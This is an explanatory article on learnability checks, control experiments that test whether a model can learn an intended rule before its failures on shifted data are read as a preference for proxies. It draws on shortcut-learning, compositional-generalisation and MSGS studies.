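# Checking that a model can learn the intended rule before testing it on shifted data

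## Two explanations for a failure on shifted data

A learnability check is a control experiment that researchers run when a machine learning model does well on data like its training data but badly on data that differ in some systematic way. The model may have learned a different rule from the one the researchers intended, or it may have been unable to learn the intended rule, at least with the training it got. Either explanation would produce the same bad score, so the researchers train the same kind of model again, from the same starting point, on data that only the intended rule fits, and see whether it succeeds.

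### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell pictures of squares from pictures of circles. The network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the program's answers match the labels on a set of example pictures. In this set, every square is red and every circle is blue. The experimenter wants the network to classify by shape, which is the intended rule, but classifying by colour also gets every training picture right. Colour is a proxy, meaning that it agrees with the intended rule on the training data but can disagree with it on other data. Training data are confounded when both rules fit them equally well, or nearly so.

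The experimenter now tests the network on pictures whose colours come from a coin toss. This difference between the training and test data is a distribution shift. About half of the test pictures are disambiguating examples, blue squares and red circles, on which the two rules give different answers. A network that classifies by shape gets nearly all of the test pictures right, while one that classifies by colour or guesses gets about half right.

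Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, put the situation into logic. Write $g$ for the intended rule and $c$ for the proxy, each of which answers yes or no. In a confounded task every positive example satisfies both, and every negative example satisfies neither. A learned rule $r$ then fits the training data perfectly as long as

$$g \wedge c \;\le\; r \;\le\; g \vee c$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $a \le b$ means that $b$ holds whenever $a$ does. In words, $r$ has to answer yes when both hold and no when neither does. On a blue square or a red circle, $r$ can do anything whatsoever.

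Training data can easily fit more than two rules. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when they were moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

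### Three reasons for a bad score

The training data may not determine the rule. This is true of the red squares, as anyone can see from the pictures. There are no blue squares, so nothing in them rules out colour as the rule.

The other explanation is inability, which means that the learner has no way of arriving at the intended rule. The learner here is the architecture, any pretraining (earlier training on other data), the training method and the training budget taken together. The network may be too small, it may get too few pictures, or the pictures may be shrunk so far that squares and circles look alike.

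Alternatively, the learner can learn the intended rule but adopts the proxy anyway. When the data are fully confounded, they fit both rules, and something about the learner tips it towards colour. But this can also happen when the data favour the intended rule. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed this in *What shapes feature representations?* using strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single layer of a network can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one, which takes several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was a poor guide to the label, the network relied on the hard one, so it was able to learn it. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on that instead, although the hard feature was still the better guide.

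When researchers say that a learner "prefers" a rule, they mean that it learns that rule in training when more than one is available. The term makes sense only if the learner could have learned the other rules too. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make this an explicit condition of their experiments on language models in *Learning Which Features Matter*.

Inspecting the training data can show whether it leaves the intended rule ambiguous, but finding out whether the model can learn that rule takes an experiment. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) called the two possible explanations for a failure "dataset weakness" and "model weakness", and noted that one failure can involve both. They took models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and that did worse on altered versions of the task, then trained them further on a small number of altered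 examples. When the alteration was an added "and true is true", one model, ESIM, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap. When it was a spelling mistake, the extra training closed no substantial part of the gap. The first result points to dataset weakness and the second to model weakness, but the original scores alone could not have distinguished them. The same question applies to more famous failures, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin it had been trained to reach, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022).

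### Running the check

The experimenter first builds unconfounded data, in which the proxy does not predict the answer. This is easy for the shapes, because the experimenter can draw new squares and circles, choose each one's colour by coin toss, and label them by shape. Proxies that nobody thought of are harder to remove. If the squares also cover more of the picture than the circles, a network can pass the check by counting coloured pixels.

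Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a set of problems about numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which is suspiciously few for learning arithmetic, though its performance on the original task fell somewhat. Three simple rules score above 80% on that set. For instance, 35% of the examples contain "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those have the same label.

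The check keeps everything else fixed: the architecture, the starting weights, the number of pictures and the number of passes through them. With a bigger network or ten times the data, the check might succeed even if the original learner could not have learned the intended rule. Even fairly small design choices matter. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the corner shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. A check on that kind of network would therefore be poor evidence about the fully connected one that failed.

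The experimenter then trains the network and scores it on the same shifted test used for the first network. The pictures in this test appear in neither training set. The resulting score is the ceiling, the highest score to expect from the first network.

Suppose a network trained on red squares and blue circles scores 52% on a test of 1,000 pictures. Guessing gives 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52% is indistinguishable from guessing. The experimenter can learn a little more by scoring the familiar and new combinations separately. A network that scores 99% on the familiar combinations and 5% on blue squares and red circles also averages 52%, but it is plainly going by colour. Even then, the separate scores don't show whether the network could have learned to use shape, because a network that cannot make out shapes would have only colour to go by.

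Suppose the learner scores 51% on the check. It fails even when only shape predicts the label, so the original 52% is no evidence about which rule it prefers. The learner may be unable to pick up shapes, half the labels may be wrong, or training may have stopped too early. The check doesn't distinguish between these causes, and the experimenter has to resolve the problem before the main experiment is informative.

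If the check instead gives a score of 95%, the learner can find a rule that works on the shifted test, with this budget and from pictures of this kind. Provided the data contain no other proxy, that rule is shape, so inability doesn't explain the failure. The remaining explanation is that the confounded data allowed a colour rule and the learner learned it. This conclusion holds for that learner and those data; a smaller network, or photographs in place of drawings, would need its own check. To handle a score in between, such as 70%, the experimenter needs a pass criterion, a score the check must reach before anyone interprets the main result.

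Both outcomes occur in practice. Warstadt and colleagues considered the task of spotting sentences that contain antonyms. Even with unambiguous training data, only one of their models, RoBERTa-base, could solve it, and they dropped the task.

Busch and colleagues found that their network could learn the intended rule, which was "contains a sphere and a small cube". The confounded training pictures came in three batches. Positives in the first batch also contained a blue object, in the second a metal one and in the third a large one, while no negative contained any of these. ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 50.0% on unconfounded pictures after training on all three batches together, and 96.96% when it was trained on unconfounded pictures from the start. The unconfounded training set had only 6,000 pictures, against 18,000 in the confounded one, which if anything makes the higher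 score more convincing evidence that the network can learn the rule.

They also made a version in which, for example, a blue object could appear among the negatives of the other two batches, so that "blue, metal or large" no longer fitted everything. ResNet-18, again trained on all the batches together, now reached 95.7% on unconfounded pictures, within 1.5 percentage points of its ceiling. So this network's trouble with the first version came from the ambiguity of the data. A second model, which extracts each object's properties before classifying, reached 70.8%, which is much closer to its own ceiling of 80.3% than to 100%.

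### Why accuracy on familiar data is no substitute

A score of 99% on held-out pictures doesn't show that the network can learn the intended rule, so it can't replace this check. Held-out pictures are ones the network didn't train on, but they come from the same source as the training data. Their squares are still red, so a network can score 99% using either the colour rule or the shape rule. The ResNet-18 that scored 50.0% on unconfounded pictures had scored 99.9% or more on held-out confounded ones. A high held-out score does show that the code runs, the labels line up and the network learned something.

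Hermann and Lampinen ran what is probably the closest real experiment to the red squares example. They trained image networks on pictures in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well, then tried to decode each feature from the networks' internal activity. They could decode colour almost perfectly but shape considerably less well, and in some layers less well than from an untrained network. When they trained the same architectures to classify by shape, with colour varying independently, shape was easy to decode from every layer they examined. This measures what a network represents, which isn't quite the same as what it answers on a shifted test, but it supports the same conclusion. In the confounded experiment, they kept the correlation in the validation pictures too, as many real datasets do, so validation accuracy could not have revealed the difference.

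This blind spot is common because people usually make a test set by splitting one dataset at random, which leaves the same proxies in both parts. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of NLP Models*, examined a model that searches biomedical abstracts for a particular interaction between proteins. On its held-out test set, 62.5% of its positive answers were right. When experts checked 30 of its high-confidence positive answers on a wider collection of abstracts, only 6 were right. A simple model based largely on surface patterns, such as the distance between the protein names, matched the original model's answers better than it matched the correct ones. Elangovan and colleagues complain that people attribute such drops to the new data being "out of distribution", a label that fits almost any new data and explains little. Their evidence that the model relied on surface patterns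 is good, but they did not train it on data free of those patterns, so we don't know whether it could have done the task without them.

### Positive and negative controls

The learnability check is like a positive control in a laboratory, which is a run where the effect should appear, included to confirm that the procedure can detect it. *Method development and clinical validation of LAMP-CRISPR/Cas12a for rapid detection* describes a test for respiratory pathogens in which rising fluorescence indicates a positive sample. If fluorescence doesn't rise in the positive control, a flat curve from the patient's sample is not evidence that the pathogen is absent, so the laboratory extracts the sample again and repeats the test.

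Drug trials are a closer parallel. According to guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, when a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the trial could not have detected an effective drug. Researchers can tell which by including a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect an effective drug, so the problem is the new drug. The network trained on unconfounded data serves the same purpose as that third group.

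The parallel with drug trials is limited because a learner often has no track record with the rule in question. An established drug does, so if it fails, people suspect the trial. When a learnability check fails, the fault may lie with either the set-up or the learner. Passing the check also doesn't make up for a test that is too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, reports an analysis with 30 trials per person that found no effect, although its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that the analysis could not have detected any effect of plausible size. With 20 test pictures instead of 1,000, the standard error on the score of a model that guesses would be 11 percentage points.

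A negative control addresses the opposite worry, that a success might have happened without the rule. The experimenter removes the key ingredient and keeps the rest. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that any effect that still appears must come from something else. In the pathogen test, a rising curve from the negative control means contamination, so a positive result from the patient no longer counts.

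*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test of rule learning that includes a control. A language model trains on invented arithmetic in which every answer is the true sum plus 18, and is then tested on additions that were not in its training data. In the control, each addition gets its own random offset between 1 and 18, so there is no rule to learn. Correct answers in the control come from chance or memory, so the model has to score higher than that on the real rule to show that it learned it.

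The control must actually lack the ingredient. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026), which studies tools that find faulty lines of code, replaced learned scores with random ones as a control. The resulting weights still correlated with a real property of the code (median correlation 0.97), so the study needed a second control.

In the squares and circles example, the experimenter could cover every shape with the same black patch and repeat the learnability check on the covered pictures. If the network still scores 95%, something in the background predicts the label, and the original 95% was not evidence that the network can learn shapes.

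## A language inference test whose training data settle the rule

It is harder to tell whether the training data settle a rule with many interacting parts than it was with the red squares and blue circles. If the test consists of new combinations of those parts, the training data may not determine the correct answers, and then a researcher learns nothing about the network from its failure. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a way to check this before testing any network. They call a training set fair if a simple reference learner, which does little more than fill in lookup tables, recovers the intended rule from it perfectly.

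### The reference learner

The definition covers rules that work in steps. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, one adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the result by 4. A composition tree lays these steps out. The inputs sit at the bottom, each node above them applies a function to the values just below it, and the top node gives the final answer. Formally, the tree assigns each node $a$ a set of possible values, $Dom(a)$, and each node above the bottom row a function

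$$Func(a): Dom(c_1) \times \dots \times Dom(c_m) \to Dom(a)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the nodes directly below $a$.

The reference learner is given the shape of the tree and, for every training example, the correct value at each node as well as the final answer. For each node, it records which output went with which inputs. Given a new example, it looks up the entries from the bottom of the tree to the top, and it fails if it needs an entry that no training example supplied. So a training set is fair if it shows each function with every combination of inputs that the function can receive, even if all the complete examples in the test are new.

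### Eight sentences of logic

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight small formulas. Each has a truth value (T or F), an arrow meaning "if ... then", an operator and a second truth value. The operator ¬ flips the value after it, and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F.

| Set | Formula | Value of the right side | Value of the whole |
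|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ ε F | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬ F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬ T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ε T | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬ T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ ε T | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬ F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ε F | F | T |

The four training formulas show both operators with both truth values, and the arrow with all four pairs of values. To evaluate T ⇒ ¬ T, the reference learner uses the third formula to evaluate ¬ T as F, then the first to evaluate T ⇒ F as F. Without the third formula, the learner would have no entry for ¬ T, and either value would fit the remaining data.

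In all four training formulas, the last truth value is the opposite of the first, so a learner without the extra help can ignore the last value and answer "F if the formula starts with T ⇒ ε, otherwise T". This rule fits every training formula but gets two of the four test formulas wrong. It is a proxy, and the training set is confounded for any learner that is free to use it.

Giving the learner the value of the right side doesn't remove this proxy, because a network can predict that value correctly and still use the shortcut for the whole formula. Giving it only the tree isn't enough either, because a formula that starts with F ⇒ is T whatever follows, so the final answers contain no information about the value of ¬ T or ε T. Settling the rule takes both the tree and the node labels.

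### Six networks on the inference task

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", which means that every angry baker eats some bread.

Geiger and colleagues built their sentences from a template with two quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), optional adjectives, an optional adverb and an optional "does not". The template allows more than $10^{26}$ sentence pairs. They kept the vocabulary easy by making any two different nouns unrelated, so that the difficulty comes from the logical words.

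The composition tree for this task matches corresponding words in the two sentences, determines how each pair is related, and combines these relations into relations between longer phrases. For example, "animal" is broader than "dog", and putting "every" before "animal" and "some" before "dog" makes the first phrase entail the second. Swapping the quantifiers reverses the entailment. A fair training set has to show each pair of quantifiers with every relation it can take as input. Some earlier tests didn't do this, including one by Samuel Bowman in 2013 that held out every example of a given pair of quantifiers, so the training data didn't determine how that pair combines relations.

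The new training set had 500,000 sentence pairs and the test set 10,000, with the three labels equally common. After confirming that the reference learner found a perfect solution, the researchers trained six networks on the hardest version, which contains only the minimum that fairness requires. Since the reference learner is given the value at every node, they also trained the networks to predict the relations between 11 pairs of shorter phrases. The scores are averages over five runs.

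| Network | How it processes the two sentences | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Averages the words of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM encoder | Reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| TreeNN | Combines the words of each sentence along a tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Attention LSTM | Reads word by word and compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
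| CompTreeNN | Follows the composition tree for both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | The same, with a more powerful combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Guessing would give 33%, but counting the negative words in the two sentences would give about 67%. An entailment always has an even number of them and a contradiction an odd number, so this rule misses only the neutral pairs. All four standard networks scored below 67% on average. TreeNN and the Attention LSTM also didn't fit their training data well, but the LSTM encoder fitted it almost perfectly and still failed the test.

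Geiger and colleagues attributed the problem to the networks' architecture. Three of the standard networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two sentences. The Attention LSTM can compare words across sentences but can't repeat the comparison for progressively longer phrases. Doubling the size of the vectors made practically no difference.

### What fairness leaves open

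The fairness result shows that the data are sufficient for a learner with the tree built in. The four standard networks had the node labels but not the tree, like the learner that could use the shortcut in the logic example. The hardest inference set was made with the same procedure as that example, which restricts how each intermediate value arises depending on the values next to it. So the standard networks may have been unable to learn the rule, or they may have found another rule that fits the training data.

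The researchers' easier training sets help distinguish these possibilities. As they relaxed the restrictions, both networks with the built-in tree quickly reached perfect scores, so their errors on the hardest set don't reflect an inability to represent the rule. The other four performed poorly until the training set overlapped so much with the test set that memorising was enough, and CBoW failed even then because it ignores word order. This suggests that those four were unable to learn the rule, at least with that training.

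This doesn't extend to all general-purpose networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on the hardest fair version of the test. It scored 88.5%, while an LSTM-based network trained from scratch scored 46.3%. BERT has no composition tree built in, but it did need the node labels, and its score fell to 54.5% without the labelled phrases. BERT differs from the LSTM in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

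In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) then brought BERT to about 100% in two ways. One was to swap phrases between training examples and relabel the results, which showed BERT the missing combinations. This is in effect a learnability check, although it also adds training examples. BERT passed, so its earlier errors were not due to an inability to represent the rule.

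The other method left the sentences unchanged and trained BERT's internal activity to match one step of the rule. The researchers copied part of that activity from one example into another, and trained the network to give the answer that the rule would give if the result of that step had been copied across. In effect, this gave the network part of the tree. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proved a related general result. Under a few assumptions, a network is guaranteed to handle new combinations of familiar steps exactly when its structure matches the task's and its intermediate values distinguish the same cases as the true ones. Seeing every step in training therefore doesn't guarantee by itself that the network will handle new combinations.

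One can also ask what the training data settle for a learner that sees only inputs and final answers. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats two fragments of input as interchangeable if the training data show both in at least $k$ of the same contexts and swapping them never changes the answer there. A new input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. By this standard, none of the four test formulas in the logic example is covered, even with $k = 1$.

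Coverage in this sense doesn't guarantee success either, because a training set can determine the answer and still give a real learner too little evidence to find it. Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on a two-step task with 50 symbols and random functions. With 5,000 training examples, every test input made of familiar steps was covered at $k = 1$. But even with 10,000 examples and very long training, the network was slow to learn inputs supported by few contexts, and learned those with more support much faster.

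### Familiar rules in unfamiliar pairings

Many tests meet a looser standard than fairness, in which every part of a test example appeared somewhere in training but not in that combination, and this is often not enough. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes robot policies that did badly on new combinations after training on small sets, even though every subtask instruction had appeared at least once. The policies did better when the training set covered pairs of instructions.

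A combination can also look newer than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of operations such as sorting and filtering a string. Networks that saw only the final outputs appeared to handle new sequences, but many of those sequences compute the same function as one in the training set. When the researchers split the data to prevent this overlap, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

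In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. The model first gets a video of two objects colliding, which shows how bouncy they are and how their masses compare. It then sees half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and predicts the next five seconds. Every test uses a held-out pairing of a physical rule and a starting state, which both appeared in training but never together. Some rules were up to 16 times as common in training as others. To measure any bias towards the common rule, the researchers used disambiguating examples, in which the common rule leads to a clearly different outcome from the rule in the video.

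The paper's own method, RIFT, was off by an average of 0.09 metres in two-dimensional scenes, compared with 0.18 for the next best method, MaNGO. In three-dimensional scenes, RIFT was off by 0.10 metres and the best alternative by 0.18. In an example with a rare rule, the path MaNGO predicted after the collision was closer to the path for the common rule than to the true one.

This design targets the first of the three explanations for a bad score, that the training data don't determine the rule. The rule and the starting state each appeared in training, so MaNGO can't have failed because either was missing, and the video supplies evidence of which rule applies. RIFT's much lower error with the same training split and videos is further evidence that the information was there. The reference learner's perfect score is similar evidence for the inference task.

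The design doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. MaNGO may be unable to work out a rule from a video, or it may be able to but fall back on the common rule anyway. To check, one could train it with common and rare rules equally frequent, a setting the benchmark includes, and score it on the same rare-rule scenes. If it then followed the rare rules, that would rule out inability. Xiao and colleagues also tested two large video models, Cosmos and Wan, whose errors exceeded 0.4 metres. They didn't train either one on these scenes, so for those two the held-out pairings don't rule out the first explanation either.

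## Sentence classifiers tested first on unambiguous tasks

Researchers can separate inability from preference by running the learnability check on every learner and setting aside those that fail. Warstadt and colleagues did this on a large scale in their 2020 study of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. They tested whether more pretraining makes a model more likely to learn rules based on grammar rather than surface rules such as "the sentence contains *the*". A model might follow a surface rule only because it can't recognise the grammar, so they also trained each model on every feature alone and interpreted its preference between two features only if it could learn both.

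### Nine features and twenty ambiguous tasks

Their dataset is the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages"). It consists of yes-or-no questions about English sentences, which a program generated from templates. The questions concern four linguistic features and five surface features.

| Type | Feature | The answer is yes if the sentence ... |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | has an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" |
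| Linguistic | Syntactic category | has an adjective |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | is a "control construction", such as "Sue is eager to sleep" |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | has its main verb in the "-ing" form |
| Surface | Absolute position | starts with "the" |
| Surface | Length | has more than a set number of words |
| Surface | Lexical content | has "the" anywhere in it |
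| Surface | Relative position | has "the" before "a", not after it |
| Surface | Orthography | Has Capitals Like A Title |

"Control construction" is a linguistics term unrelated to control experiments. In "Sue is eager to sleep", which is a control construction, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who sleeps. "Sue is likely to sleep" has the same word order but is not a control construction, because "likely" describes the sleeping rather than Sue.

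Each of the nine features has its own control task, in which only that feature predicts the label. These are the learnability checks. Pairing every linguistic feature with every surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks, in which both features predict every training label. The test sentences then separate the two. Here is the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content:

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Used in |
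|---|---|---|---|
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | Training |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | Training |
| These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | Test |
| These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | Test |

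All four sentences have exactly one verb in the "-ing" form, so checking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence doesn't help. The model has to identify the main verb or rely on the word "the".

The correct answers on the test follow the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues score a model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and those labels, which they call the linguistic bias score:

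$$\mathrm{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong ones. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature, since it then gets every test sentence wrong. A score of 0 means the model has no consistent bias toward either feature, which could come from mixing the two rules or from guessing.

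### The 0.7 criterion

A score of −1 has the same weakness as the separate scores for blue squares and red circles, because the model may have been able to detect only the surface feature. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that can't judge sentence length would seem to prefer grammar on every task that pairs grammar with length. Both surface and linguistic features therefore need control tasks.

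Warstadt and colleagues ran every task at three learning rates, which determine how much each training step changes the network. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task at one learning rate, they excluded its results at that rate from every task involving that feature. Failing the control for morphology excludes a model's results on five of the 20 ambiguous tasks, and failing the one for length excludes four. The plots of individual tasks still show the failed runs as grey points, which is good practice because dropping runs can bias a summary.

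The threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, since it means 85% correct on a test with equally many yes and no labels and the same error rate on both. A model that scores 0.75 on one control task and 1.0 on another passes both, but comparing its preference for those two features is not an even test. Length may be an example. Warstadt and colleagues found that most models chose the linguistic feature over length. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of how retrieval affects language models, also used MSGS and describes length as the hardest surface feature to detect. The models may therefore have chosen length less often partly because it was hard to learn.

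The original study also ran each control task only once per model and learning rate, so a borderline pass could be luck. *More Room for Language* ran each pair of features 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four learning rates.

### Testing the control on unfamiliar sentences

A control task is useful only if a model can't pass it by memorising. Warstadt and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by John Hewitt and Percy Liang that a classifier can score perfectly even on random labels if its training and test data come from the same source. So they test every control task on sentences from new templates. In the example above, the second verb is in a clause that follows "hated" or "hating" in training and the noun "reports" in the test. Where a feature depends on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses words from a separate list.

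The ambiguous tasks change templates between training and test in the same way as the control tasks, so the control score already reflects any difficulty with unfamiliar sentences and is a suitable ceiling. Warstadt and colleagues also held out ambiguous sentences from the new templates. Both rules give the right answer on these, so a low score means that the new templates are causing errors, whichever rule the model learned.

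They also removed some less obvious proxies. For morphology, the sentences without an irregular past tense all have plural present-tense verbs, as in "the cats meow". With other verb forms, a classifier could have relied on an ending such as "-s" or a helper such as "have". For adjectives, they noticed that "tall" in "Lincoln was tall" is a single lower-case word after the verb, so they added test sentences such as "Lincoln was president".

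The antonym task they dropped had similar safeguards, with 21 pairs of adjectives and 21 pairs of verbs split between the training and test sets. If they had kept it, the 0.7 criterion would have removed every model except RoBERTa-base, by far the most heavily pretrained, and they could not have compared models with different amounts of pretraining. They also excluded several linguistic features because early experiments showed that their models did not encode them.

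This is a sensible way to design a comparison, but it limits one conclusion. Lightly pretrained models can mostly learn the remaining features, so the finding that a little pretraining is enough to represent linguistic features applies to these four, and perhaps not to grammar in general.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They trained each of the 13 models once on each of the nine control tasks and four times on each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, with a different amount of disambiguating data each time. They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 267 runs per model and 3,471 overall.

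Most models scored close to 1 on most control tasks, but models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on syntactic category and syntactic construction. On the fully ambiguous tasks, the 12 smaller-scale models clearly favoured surface features overall. Only RoBERTa-base had a consistent linguistic bias, and even it often used the surface rule.

The models needed much more training data to prefer a linguistic feature than to represent it. In this study, a model represents a feature if it can learn a rule based on it when nothing else predicts the label, and prefers the feature if it still learns that rule when another rule fits equally well. Models trained on 100 million words could generally represent all four linguistic features, but a preference for them only began to appear somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Without the control tasks, the surface bias of the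 100-million-word models would have looked like ignorance of grammar.

Passing a control task shows that a model can learn the rule from its pretrained starting point, which is all the comparison needs. It may not show that the pretrained model already represented the feature, because the model trains on thousands of labelled sentences before the test and may learn part of the feature then.

The models differ in more than the amount of training text. RoBERTa-base, the only model trained on 30 billion words, also trained on news and web pages, so the step up from 1 billion words changes the kind of text too. The 1-million-word models are smaller than the rest, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million.

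The preferences varied a good deal from pair to pair. Among the surface features, reliance on capital letters was the hardest to overcome, followed by reliance on the presence of "the" and on word order. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually generalized by grammar rather than by the presence of "the" without any disambiguating data. Even when "the" predicted every training label perfectly, the model tended to learn a more abstract rule, such as one about the form of the main verb.

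### Small amounts of disambiguating data

Real training data usually contain some evidence against a proxy. To imitate this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with disambiguating examples, labelled by the linguistic feature. The number of these examples needed to change a model's rule measures how strong its bias is, which distinguishes between models that all choose the surface rule on fully ambiguous data. Researchers have since mixed disambiguating levels into the training of game-playing agents in much the same way.

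| Words of pretraining | Bias with no disambiguating data | Share at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic, but not reliably | Already under way at 0% |

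These thresholds pool all 20 tasks, and individual tasks can differ. When the models could classify sentences by either irregular verbs or capital letters, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences, while the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped classifying by capitals but never learned to classify by verbs.

When 1% of the training sentences are disambiguating, the surface rule still classifies 99% of the training sentences correctly. A model that switches to the intended rule therefore gets only 100 more of them right.

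### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The idea of adding small doses comes from a 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, who called it "inoculation". Their method exposes a trained model to a little of the data it fails on, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen. They stop the extra training when performance on the original development data has not improved for five passes, then score the model again on both the original test set and the "challenge" set it failed.

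| Result of the extra training | What it suggests | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety, and the model could have learned the task | Irrelevant phrases added to the second sentence |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't adapt, at least with this much exposure | Spelling mistakes; irrelevant phrases that lengthen the first sentence |
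| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains give-away patterns | Number problems; reading comprehension with a distracting sentence |

When a hundred examples close the gap, the model can hardly have learned a whole new skill from them, because they are less than 0.03% of the original training set. It already had most of what it needed, but its training data lacked some variety.

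When neither score changes, the size of the initial gap matters. ESIM, one of the two inference models, initially lost only 2.5% on the lengthened sentences. The spelling result is firmer. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter, and it did no better, so the problem wasn't just that misspelled words were missing from ESIM's vocabulary.

A fall in the original score often means that the model has found a shortcut in the challenge data. In the reading comprehension set, each paragraph ends with an added misleading sentence. After 400 examples, the BiDAF model had closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on the original test. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, so it would miss answers that appeared there. An unbalanced challenge set causes a similar problem. If every label is "contradiction", the model can learn to always give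 that answer.

Later work found the same trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested models that reason about tables and gave them 100, 200 or 300 altered examples. The models' scores rose on difficult altered examples but fell on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) used challenge examples to improve weak models rather than to diagnose their weaknesses, and addressed the concern that a model may overfit to quirks of the challenge set.

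Inoculation can suggest that a model is unable to learn a rule when the MSGS control tasks show that it can. Lightly pretrained models struggled with some features on the control tasks, but not with morphology. The 1-million-word models could learn the rule about irregular verbs from data that fitted only that rule. If a researcher had inoculated these models with 100 sentences and they still hadn't adopted the rule, the logic of inoculation would have suggested a weakness in the model. The actual cause would have been that 100 sentences were too few to outweigh thousands that also fitted the rule about capitals. So when inoculation with a few examples fails, it's worth training on fully unconfounded data before concluding that the model can't learn the rule.

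### How the BabyLM challenge used MSGS

BabyLM is a competition to pretrain language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, at most 100 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first round, held that year. The organisers revealed MSGS to the entrants two weeks before the results deadline and gave it 20% of the overall score. They used five of the control tasks and six of the ambiguous ones, which paired three linguistic features with two surface features. They left out the small amounts of disambiguating data.

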